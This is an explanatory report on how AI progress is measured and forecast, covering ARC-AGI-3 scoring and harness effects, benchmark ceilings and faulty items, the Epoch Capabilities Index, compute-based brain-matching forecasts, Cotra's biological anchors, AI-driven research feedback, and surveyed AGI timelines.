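To penalise wasteful play, ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of moves a typical person needs by the number the model needs, then squaring the result. A model that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels count as zero, and later levels count for more than early ones. If a model improves from needing five times as many moves as the person to needing the same number, its score for the level rises 25-fold. Without the squaring, it would rise fivefold.

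Testers stop a model after about five times as many moves as a human, so a finished level earns at least about 4%. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% overall, so it must have left at least seven eighths of the levels unfinished, using the same level weights as the score.

When the starting score is this low, tiny changes in it have a large effect on the multiple. The Decoder reported a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at the launch, under an earlier rule that compared models with the second-best human player instead of the median one. The new rule raised the score by a quarter of a percentage point, which halves the multiple for any later score. In the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called GPT-5.6 Sol 20 times better than GPT-5.5 because it scored 7.8% instead of 0.43%. The score was 18 times as high, but the shortfall from a perfect score had fallen by only 7%.

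At high scores, the shortfall from 100% changes proportionally faster than the score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in December. That is 1.3 times Astra's score, but its shortfall is half as large.

### Software and special training

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes it the game and controls what it can remember between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. With similar settings, Astra scored 99.9% on the games that ARC Prize uses for its rankings.

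ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The standard harness treats all models alike, while the other lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. Either harness can be used to measure growth if it produced both of the scores being compared. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. This mistake raises the multiple from 8 to 13. It raises the increase in the odds much more, from 20-fold to almost 12,000-fold, because odds grow without limit as a score approaches 100%.

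Developers can also train a model for a particular kind of test. In July, Claude Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8% to 30.2%, which ARC Prize attributed to better reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Its reasoning may well have improved too, but the nearly fourfold rise on ARC-AGI-3 probably overstates the improvement.

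### Ceilings and faulty questions

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score when it came out in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). ASCII.jp's Japanese news article *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. That is almost a 20-fold rise, and a score of 5% can rise at most 20-fold. A hundredfold rise is possible only from 1% or less, so whether a benchmark can show one depends on how hard its designers made it.

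The two scores also come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it gets no credit, so the early models' true score may have been higher than 5%. One more correct answer out of 50 would have raised the first score to about 7% and lowered the later multiple from 20 to 14.

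SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, had similar problems. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 tasks, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so if no honest solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be 84%. If a model's score then rose from 42% to 80%, its failures would fall 2.9-fold, from 58% to 20%, but its failures on the sound tasks would fall more than tenfold, from 42% of the benchmark to 4%.

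OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the tasks. Such leaks exaggerate progress, because a newer model may reproduce a memorized solution to a task that an older model had to solve.

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as leading models approach the highest possible score. Designers then write harder ones, and ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Testing a claim about a decade therefore requires several successive benchmarks and a way to combine their scores.

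### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models from different years on one scale, even if they never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a test. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. Together they predict the model's score:

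score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

This is a logistic curve, shaped like a flattened S. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Near 0% and 100% the curve is almost flat, so even a large difference in ability hardly changes the score. The steepness determines how quickly the score rises in between.

Scores from models tested on several benchmarks show how the benchmarks compare in difficulty. Suppose two benchmarks both have a steepness of 1, and a model scores 50% on the easy one and 5% on the hard one. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and ln(19) is 2.94, so the hard benchmark is 2.94 units more difficult. If another model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its ability is 2.94 units above the first model's, even if it was never tested on the easy one.

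Ho and colleagues fitted all the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models provide few links between benchmarks.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, because predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every ability and difficulty, or if all abilities and difficulties are doubled and every steepness is halved. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

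| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has grown about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In September 2026, the institute estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024.

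The index is an interval scale, like Elo ratings, so the ratio of two scores, such as the 1.33 between Astra's and GPT-4's, is meaningless. Gains can still be compared, and the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

Whether progress really accelerated is less certain. Ho and colleagues also found that the rate rose in April 2024 from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, just short of the doubling they required to count it as an acceleration. When they tested their method on simulated data without any acceleration, it gave a false positive in 38% of cases on average.

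A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models do better than the curve predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The number depends on the choice of benchmarks too, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

### What a point is worth

Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and converts it into expected scores on each benchmark. The same gain in the index can raise different scores by different amounts. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a gain of one unit of ability raises a score of 1% to 2.7%, or 2.7 times as high, and a score of 50% to 73%, or 1.5 times as high.

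Odds change more regularly, because on any one benchmark a gain of x units multiplies them by e^(αx), where α is the benchmark's steepness, wherever the model starts. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, or 5.5 units in a decade if that rate held. With a steepness of 1, as on WinoGrande, that multiplies the odds by 245. If the benchmark is half as steep, the factor is 16, and if it is twice as steep, the factor is about 60,000. The same gain in ability can therefore multiply the odds by far more or far less than a hundred.

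Ho and colleagues also converted ability into METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, which has an ability of 1.60, and 181 minutes for GPT-5, which has an ability of 2.65. METR's estimates from January 2026 were 3.5 and 214 minutes. A gain of 0.55 units of ability lengthens the horizon 7.6-fold, but like METR's figures, this is a multiple of task length, not of ability.

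Another conversion uses training compute. Within a family of models built by the same methods, ability rises with the logarithm of compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + constant

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with only four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. With that value and no change in methods, a gain of 0.55 units would take about 26 times as much compute (e^(0.55 / 0.168)). But k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three generations, so the factor could be from 16 to 98.

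### A longer record of the state of the art

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, looked at about five decades of AI research and found much slower growth. They compared computing power and the number of researchers with several measures of output, including papers, patents, chess ratings and a new index of benchmark records. They built the index in five steps:

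1. They took results from Papers With Code, a public database, for 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset.
2. Whenever a model set a record, they calculated its percentage improvement over the previous one.
3. They averaged the improvements made on each day, giving more weight to benchmarks with many results.
4. They multiplied the average by the number of records broken that day and divided it by the number of benchmarks added in the past year.
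5. They raised the index by the resulting percentage, so that daily gains compound as they do in a stock market index.

In symbols:

index today = index yesterday × (1 + average improvement × records broken / benchmarks added in the past year)

If models break two records in a day by an average of 5%, and researchers added 500 benchmarks in the past year, the index rises by 0.05 × 2 / 500, or 0.02%.

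The index has no ceiling, because new benchmarks keep replacing the saturated ones. But its growth rate depends on how researchers report their results. If the best accuracy on a benchmark rises from 90% to 99%, the method counts this as a 10% improvement. If researchers report the error rate instead, it falls from 10% to 1%, and the method counts this as a 90% improvement.

Douglas and Verstyuk found that computing power doubled about every two years, while the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years. The benchmark index and the measure of chess performance both doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. The chess result fits the gain of 50 Elo points a year that Felten used, which doubles a program's odds against its predecessor about every 2.4 years.

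### Why output grew a fifth as fast as computing

Papers and patents doubled once for every five doublings of computing power. To explain this ratio, Douglas and Verstyuk used a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard economic formula for how capital and labour combine to produce output:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in relevant jobs, and A is their productivity. Five doublings in ten years make K 32 times as large. If L and A stay the same, output doubles, because 32^0.2 = 2.

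The 0.2 comes from capital's share of the value added by American research and development firms, not from the AI data. In competitive markets, each input should earn a share of revenue equal to its exponent. Employees receive about 80% of the value these firms add, which leaves 20% for capital. (In the whole US economy, capital gets about 45%.) Douglas and Verstyuk then fitted only one constant for each measure of output. The formula explained 66% of the variation for image recognition and 93% for patents, with the other measures in between.

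That is a good result for such a simple formula, but it does not establish the cause. Quantities that rise steadily tend to correlate with one another, and the longest series has only 26 data points. The five-to-one ratio is exact only if the number of researchers stays constant, but that number grew. If it grew 3% a year, for example, output should have doubled about every seven and a half years instead of every ten.

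The formula alone also does not explain why the benchmark index grew so much faster than the number of papers. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing rose. Nvidia's revenue, for instance, went from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. But in their formula, a sixfold increase in computing raises output only 1.4-fold, which is too little to explain the gap. Growth in the compute used to train individual models fits better. Sevilla and colleagues found that this compute doubled about every six months after 2010. Output grows a fifth as fast as computing in the formula, so it would double about every 2.5 years.

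If the formula is right, a hundredfold increase in output from compute alone would take 100^5, or ten billion, times as much compute. The current trend in training compute implies ten-millionfold growth per decade, which would give only 25-fold growth in output.

### From six months to 66 years

At the rates these studies found, a hundredfold rise would take very different lengths of time:

| Measure | Growth | Time to a hundredfold rise |
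|---|---|---|
| AI papers and patents (Douglas and Verstyuk) | Doubling every 10 years | 66 years |
| Index of benchmark records (Douglas and Verstyuk) | Doubling every 2.5 to 3 years | 17 to 20 years |
| Odds of success on WinoGrande (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 times a year | 8.4 years |
| Time horizon predicted from ability (Ho and colleagues) | 7.6 times a year | 2.3 years |
| Compute for the same gain with unchanged methods (Ho and colleagues) | 26 times a year | 1.4 years |
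| Best ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard harness (ARC Prize) | 125 times in six months | Just under six months |

The time for ARC-AGI-3 mostly reflects how low the first score was. Counts of papers and patents measure what researchers publish rather than what models can do. Douglas and Verstyuk's index comes closer to measuring capability, but it averages over thousands of mostly narrow benchmarks, while Ho and colleagues track the best general models.

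All three times from Ho and colleagues come from one trend, a gain of 0.55 units a year. The odds on WinoGrande come closest to growing a hundredfold per decade, but only because that benchmark happens to have a steepness of 1. The odds are also a poor guide to practical value when scores are this high. The fitted curve implies that GPT-5 should already score about 93% on WinoGrande. Ten more years of the same progress would multiply its odds by 245 but raise its score by only seven percentage points, to 99.97%.

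## Forecasts: how long could such growth last?

Past growth rates do not show how long growth will last, so forecasters either pick a target and calculate when a trend will reach it, or look at what the trend depends on. The oldest forecasts of machine intelligence used the computing power of the human brain as the target and assumed that Moore's law would continue until computers matched it.

One of the earliest came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls a chart he made in 1974, in which the cost of a transistor had fallen a hundredfold every decade, from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. He combined trends like this with an estimate of the brain's computing power, using what amounts to this formula:

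years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain's computing power / computer's power today)

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the brain's estimated computing power, so errors in that estimate have little effect. If computing grows a hundredfold per decade, a tenfold error moves the date by only five years. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait.

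### The brain as a target

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did similar work.

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
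3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10^14 instructions per second.
4. The computing power available to AI programs had reached 500 million instructions per second by 1998 and was doubling every year. Moravec expected home computers to match the brain before 2030.

Going from 500 million to 10^14 takes 17.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, they would finish in 2016, at one every 18 months in 2024, and at one every two years in 2033. His date therefore allowed for some slowdown.

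Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the power he attributed to a brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction. If it were actually a thousandth, the same match would imply that the brain is about 30 times as powerful as he estimated.

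The philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower bound. For an upper bound, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted signals between neurons:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 connections × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this down to 10^17 operations per second, though his dates fit the unrounded figure better. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 per second.

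Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, arrived at 2 × 10^16 with a similar count. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, also argued that the doubling time itself was shrinking, from three years in the early twentieth century to one year by 2001. In his model, computing power V grows with knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge accumulates faster when people have more computing power and spend more on it:

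dV/dt = constant × N × V

If the spending N stays constant, V grows exponentially. If N also grows exponentially, the growth rate of V keeps rising.

| Forecast | Brain's power (operations per second) | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, supercomputer, lower bound | 10^14 | 2004–2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L passed it by 2005 |
| Bostrom, supercomputer, upper bound | 10^17 | 2015–2024 | Summit passed it in 2018 |
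| Kurzweil, supercomputer | 2 × 10^16 | By 2010 | China's Tianhe-2 passed it in 2013 |
| Moravec, home computer | 10^14 | Before 2030 | Graphics cards for games passed it by 2022 |
| Kurzweil, $1,000 of computing | 2 × 10^16 | About 2023 | A Blackwell chip reached it in 2024, but for tens of thousands of dollars |

The hardware forecasts did well, though the last two results rely on a generous measure of speed. The graphics cards and Blackwell reach these speeds only with low-precision numbers, and Blackwell also needs sparsity. Moravec also required a general-purpose computer with 100 million megabytes of memory. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading graphics card of 2022, has 24,000 megabytes, about 1/4,000 of that amount.

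Kurzweil overestimated the growth rate. The curve he fitted to twentieth-century computers implied that computing per dollar would be more than doubling every year by 2023. According to Epoch AI's sales data, it grew by about 50% a year from 2023 to 2025. The acceleration he had seen in the 1990s did not continue.

None of this hardware became an artificial brain in the way Bostrom expected. He guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning methods for engineers to imitate them. AlexNet succeeded in 2012, but its developers trained it with backpropagation, which Bostrom had called biologically unrealistic and thought would not scale well. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

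### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a computer could run a mind. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI. She defined this as AI that could raise the world economy's growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%.

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated how much compute such training would have needed with 2020 methods, using several comparisons with biology, or "anchors". The main anchors assume a model about ten times the size of a human brain, to allow for inefficiency, and differ in how long each training task takes, from seconds to years. The largest anchor is the total computation of all animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra reserved 10% probability for the possibility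 that every anchor was much too low.

She then projected that better methods would lower the requirement, hardware would get cheaper, and spending would rise. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimates that the training she had in mind would have cost around a million trillion dollars when he wrote. She expected this cost to fall while developers' budgets grew to $1 trillion and beyond, making transformative AI likely once the budgets could cover the cost.

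Karnofsky summarises the result as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gives her own 2020 estimates as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

In a 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander judged her method good but her date about twenty years too late. Cotra had expected effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures put the growth at 10.7-fold. The distance to her target was about 12 powers of ten:

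12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Most of the error came from underestimating how fast methods would improve. Cotra started from OpenAI's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress of about 30% a year for harder tasks, but the measured rate for language models was about 200% a year. She had warned that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

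Alexander cites John Crox's recalculation, which uses Epoch AI's rates in a later version of the model and gives a date of 2030. This date agrees with other recent forecasts, but they could all be wrong. The estimates of progress in methods are also uncertain, as the disagreements among efficiency studies showed. The retrospective shows that one poorly known growth rate can move such a forecast by decades, and that removing most of the disputed anchors hardly changes it.

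### Does the program follow the hardware?

The main objection to all these forecasts is that a computer as powerful as a brain would still need the right program. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a founder of AI research, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked theory. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Kurzweil accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and expected engineers to get the program by scanning the brain and copying its design.

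Moravec replied that compute had been a fair guide to when methods start to work. Computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers bought ever cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second, and progress was poor. Programs that could read most printed text appeared when common computers reached ten million instructions per second, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared after they passed 100 million.

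Deep learning later followed the same pattern. Backpropagation became popular in the 1980s but did not transform image recognition until 2012, when researchers had fast GPUs and a collection of more than a million labelled images. The images mattered too, so compute was only part of the reason. It is also easier to tell which method was limited by hardware after it has succeeded, and in 1998 Bostrom considered the right method but favoured another.

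Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives the modern version of the argument. He puts the brain's power at about 10^15 operations per second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 30. Learning what an adult knows therefore takes about

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

Training runs passed this amount around 2023, and Grok 4 used about 500 times as much. AI still did worse than people at many tasks, so Erdil concludes that its learning methods were inferior to the brain's.

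He then estimates the chance of finding better ones. He assumes the search will succeed once total compute reaches some amount between what developers have already used (perhaps 10^30 FLOP) and a physical limit on how much useful computing evolution could have done (10^45 FLOP). He treats each power of ten in this range as equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of the 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse method with more compute.

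If compute grew only a hundredfold in a decade, it would cover two of the 15 powers of ten, giving a 13% chance before halving. These percentages depend almost entirely on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, which Erdil justifies only by the lack of better information. Still, his calculation separates the measurable growth of hardware from the unpredictable arrival of the method.

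Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected to Cotra's report. He argued that researchers would not wait until the 2050s for existing methods to become affordable and would probably find a better one first. According to Alexander, no such method had appeared by early 2026, but existing methods had advanced fast enough to make earlier dates plausible anyway.

### Power, chips, money and text

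Whatever compute can achieve, its growth depends on physical and financial resources. A hundredfold increase in ten years would need far less of them than a continuation of recent trends:

| Resource | Starting point | After ten years of hundredfold growth | After ten years of recent trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one training run | $100 million | $190 million | $28 trillion |
| Power for the leading AI computer | 300 megawatts | 3,200 megawatts | 300,000 megawatts |
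| Text for one training run | 15.6 trillion tokens | 156 trillion tokens | 49,000 trillion tokens |

The table uses rates from earlier sections. The hundredfold column assumes that compute per dollar keeps growing 49% a year and compute per watt 25% a year. For text, both columns assume that training data grows with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues found it should.

Recent trends would become unaffordable within the decade, since they lead to a training run costing $28 trillion, nearly as much as the United States economy produces in a year. Growing a hundredfold per decade would be far cheaper, because better hardware would provide most of the growth and spending would have to rise only about 6% a year. If compute per dollar doubled only every three years, spending would have to rise tenfold over the decade, which is still possible if the technology earns enough.

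Electric power may become a problem sooner. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need about 9,000 megawatts in 2030, as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. If power demand started at 300 megawatts and doubled every year for ten years, it would exceed half the average electricity use of the United States. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined several limits and found power the tightest. It estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times the estimate for Grok 4, would be feasible by 2030. Compute would reach that level in 2029 if it grew fivefold a year, but not until about 2038 if it grew a hundredfold per decade, by which time utilities could have built more power plants.

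Chip production also limits the largest training runs. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, while sales of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold. Suppose a developer's largest run uses 1% of the world's AI chips and its duration can't increase. If the run's compute grew fivefold a year and the world's capacity grew 2.5-fold, the developer would need every AI chip in the world in less than seven years. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so a memory shortage can limit production even when chip factories have spare capacity.

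The supply of text is harder to expand. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Starting from the 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1, recent trends would exhaust the 300 trillion in about 2028, while hundredfold growth over ten years would use only half of it. Developers can also reuse text, train on images and video, or have models generate exercises with answers that a program can check. These substitutes loosen the limit, but nobody knows how well they would replace new text over a decade.

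### AI that does AI research

Growth could also speed up if AI takes over the research that improves AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether better software could drive such an acceleration with a fixed amount of hardware. Better AI would do more research, which would produce better AI. But researchers make the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

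The outcome depends on whether each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. Let r be the number of doublings it yields. In a simple version of the model, once AI does all the research, research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency S, and

growth rate of S = constant × S^(1 − 1/r)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the following ones take:

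| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With r = 2, the model produces infinitely many doublings within 41 months, though growth would reach physical limits long before that. With r below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even with AI doing all the research. The steady exponential growth in the hundredfold claim requires r to be exactly 1. Fully automating AI research would therefore probably make growth speed up or slow down rather than continue at a steady rate.

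Past data give a rough value of r:

r = doublings of efficiency / doublings of research effort over the same period

Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between eight months for training (95% interval: 5 to 14) and just under four months for the cost of running them. Forethought measures research effort by the number of human researchers, which probably grew more slowly than efficiency, and concludes that r is probably above 1.

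The result depends heavily on what counts as effort, because researchers also need computers for their experiments. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled about every seven months since 2022. If computing were the only input, r would be about 1.2 with Forethought's six-month figure and about 0.9 with the eight-month figure. The periods do not match exactly, but the comparison shows that a small change could reverse the conclusion.

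Forethought sees two main obstacles, the fixed supply of computing for experiments and the months it can take to train each new model. It replies that more efficient software also makes experiments and training runs faster. That helps if small experiments are a good guide to large models. If researchers can test an idea only at full scale, automated researchers will spend more time waiting for computers as their number grows.

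Tom Davidson added this kind of feedback to Cotra's model in 2023, and according to Alexander, the median date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) moved from 2053 to 2043. But when Cunningham and colleagues looked at evidence from actual research in September 2026, they found that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. This is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, because if AI tools double the speed of research once and then speed it up no further, progress becomes faster but does not keep accelerating.

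### Does learning get harder?

In Kurzweil's model, more knowledge always makes the next discovery easier, so the model has no term for diminishing returns. The economist Benjamin Jones argued the opposite in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge grows, people need longer to learn what others have already discovered, so they specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams.

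AI could avoid part of this burden. Moravec pointed out that a robot's learning can be copied, so a new machine starts with everything an earlier one learned. Developers do the training once, while every human generation has to study from the beginning. But copying existing knowledge does not make the next discovery easier.

Moore's law shows that exponential growth can continue even as discoveries get much harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of chips had come to take more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s, which is about 4.2 doublings of effort. Density doubled every two years, or about 21 times over the same four decades or so, which makes r, the number of doublings of density per doubling of effort, about 5. Progress continued because the industry kept hiring more researchers.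 With a constant number of researchers, the doublings would have taken longer and longer.

The ratio for chips does not apply to AI software, and it can differ greatly between fields. Forethought cites an analysis of many families of algorithms, which found that close to half had barely improved in efficiency over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average.

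### From 2028 to 2116

Recent forecasts differ by almost a century, partly because they use different methods and partly because they predict different events.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds a model of AI progress. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The model's original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute reaching this milestone would take. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

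In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results for AGI, which it defines as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation.

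| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo), 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | 2116 |

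The Automated Coder could arrive decades before AGI without contradicting any of these forecasts, since it needs to replace only one kind of worker. The institute's median of 2050 also makes AGI seem closer than its experts predicted, because it covers only the cases in which AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be about 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, and the year with an even chance must be later.

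The two AI Impacts dates are harder to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the median date for occupations is 69 years later than the one for tasks. This gap suggests that many researchers have no settled view of the date and that the wording of the question strongly affects their answers. In the 2022 survey, the median for tasks was 2060, 13 years later than in the 2023 survey.

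### What a forecast can establish

A forecast from a trend depends on its assumptions. Cotra's date depends on her estimates of the requirement and the growth rates, and people can check each estimate separately before that date arrives. Alexander could therefore identify the error in her estimate of how fast methods improve without waiting for transformative AI. A survey answer gives people less to check because the respondent may not have made an explicit calculation.

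Extending a trend also works better for what AI can already do than for new abilities. Erdil reproduces the researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which does not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text. Nobody could have predicted these abilities from the rate at which the listed ones improved. For such cases, Erdil prefers estimates based on the brain, which predicted roughly when the hardware would arrive but were much less successful in predicting how the programs would work.

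Probabilities are difficult to judge from a single event. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, that won't prove Cotra's 15% estimate wrong, since events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven. Checking whether events a forecaster gives a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time requires many predictions with known outcomes. Short-term predictions allow this check, and the AI Futures Project has published one in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But someone who is good at predicting next year's test scores may still be bad at predicting the 2040s.

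Agreement among forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks. The AI Futures Project's original model relied on METR's time horizons, and Crox's recalculation relied on Epoch AI's growth rates. METR and Epoch AI study the same leading models, often on similar tasks in mathematics and programming. If these tasks exaggerate how well AI does in ordinary work, several forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

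A date for AGI does not give a growth rate for capability. If AGI arrived in 2047, capability might have grown a hundredfold per decade until then, or might have improved slowly for 15 years and then very quickly.
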